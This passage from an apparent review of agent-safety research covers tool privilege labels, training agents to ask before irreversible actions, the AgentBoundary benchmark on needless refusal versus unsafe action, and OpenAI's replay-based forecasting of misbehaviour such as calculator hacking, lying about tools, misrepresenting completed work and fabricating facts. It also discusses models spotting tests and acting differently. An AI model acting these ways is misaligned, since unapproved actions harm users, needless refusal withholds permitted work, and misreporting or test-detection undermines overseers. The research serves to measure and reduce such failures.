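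Labels can also be wrong. A language model wrote them from the tools' names and descriptions, and a person who checked 150 tools disagreed with the type of privilege it gave for 27 of them. In 20 of those cases, the model had chosen "write" and the person thought the tool could "administer", so the labels may understate some tools' power. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the ratings with random numbers, the labels still reduced premature choices in both models tested. This suggests that labels can help despite occasional mistakes, but an agent that relies on them could follow a false label that makes a dangerous tool look harmless. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels alongside enforced limits, and taking them only from a trusted source.

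### Asking before an irreversible action

An agent may also learn to be careful with particular tools without learning why. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small language models on examples from an office assistant with 18 tools. The agent in these examples proposed each irreversible action, such as deleting an event or sending an email, and waited for the user to agree. The models saw each tool's name, description and parameters, but no explicit statement of its effect.

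Before training, a Qwen3-4B model took 94 irreversible actions without asking in 498 office tasks. After training, it took none. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested both versions in an online shop with 17 unfamiliar tools. The original model paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 7 times in 547 tasks, but the trained model did so 37 times. A version trained on data with fewer needless refusals did so 24 times, although it completed more tasks than the original.

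The likely explanation is that the models had learned to ask before using certain office tools, rather than before doing anything irreversible. Unlike a rule about names, a rule about effects also covers a new tool for placing orders. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples. The number of unapproved actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which was not statistically significant, and successful purchases rose from 32% to 50%. Stated effects may carry over to new tools better than names do, but the evidence is weak, and the original model still did better than either version.

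Training for one kind of restraint can also weaken another. When Kovalenko and Redchych added examples that taught the model to decline requests that none of its tools suited, unapproved actions in the shop rose to 64.

The simulated user approved every proposal it recognised, even a proposal to act on the wrong item. The experiment therefore measured whether agents asked, but not whether asking prevented harm or how soon a real person would tire of answering. Because every email counted as irreversible, a busy office worker could face many requests for approval.

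### Scoring success, harm and refusal separately

Safety measures can look effective because an agent does very little. In the scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues ran without help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made premature choices in 1.5% of them but completed only 19.9%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and reported the failure, although a second try would have worked.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off with 1,000 groups of four tasks. The tasks in each group use the same tools and similar steps but differ in how risky they look and whether the agent has permission. For example, an agent that judges only by appearances will refuse a task that looks risky but is permitted, and will carry out one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action.

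| Model | Completed risky-looking permitted tasks | Handled routine-looking forbidden tasks safely | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% | 78.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% | 41.7% |

A single combined score would hide differences between models. Kimi K3 and the uncensored Qwen model have almost the same average, but Kimi acted unsafely on about one forbidden task in 200 and Qwen on one in three. A harm score alone would also be misleading about SmolLM3-3B, which handled most forbidden tasks safely but could complete hardly any tasks of any kind.

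Needless refusal must also be distinguished from failure through incompetence. Yang and colleagues count a failure as needless refusal only if the agent could still have completed the task safely and its record shows that it misjudged the risk or its permissions. The remedies differ, since using a more capable model may fix incompetence without making the agent less cautious.

Scoring forbidden and permitted tasks separately also shows whether a safeguard interferes with permitted work. Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent, which writes a program that checks an agent's tool calls and blocks unsafe ones. With GuardAgent, all four models tested were safer on forbidden tasks that looked routine, but three completed fewer permitted tasks that looked risky. GPT-5.5's completion rate on those permitted tasks fell from 28.7% to 18.2%.

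They also trained a second model to correct the agent's reasoning before each action. This doubled GPT-5.5's completion of those tasks to 57.8% without making it less safe on forbidden tasks that looked routine. But its safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, a loss that the two main measures did not show.

The scores come from a language-model judge that rates each attempt from 0 to 3. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for risk. But a score of 2 passes and a score of 1 fails, so a one-point disagreement can reverse a result.

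### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Artificial tests cannot show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to forecast this before a model is released. They take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models count how often each known kind occurs. After the release, the researchers repeat the counts on real conversations with the new model to check the forecasts.

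The table compares some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened. The figures are cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

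The method predicted the sharp rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer when it became more common, and underestimated its rate 21-fold. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have underestimated that rate about threefold. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than that assumption, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

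To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's release with GPT-5.4 itself. A faithful replay would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not. They therefore attribute most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences, and say they have since corrected the main one they suspected.

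Tools make a faithful replay harder, because their results depend on files and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

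Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked to judge, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of standard evaluations.

Rare disasters are still hard to forecast. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Replayed conversations also predate the new model's release, so they are little help in predicting how it would use a dangerous tool that earlier models did not have.
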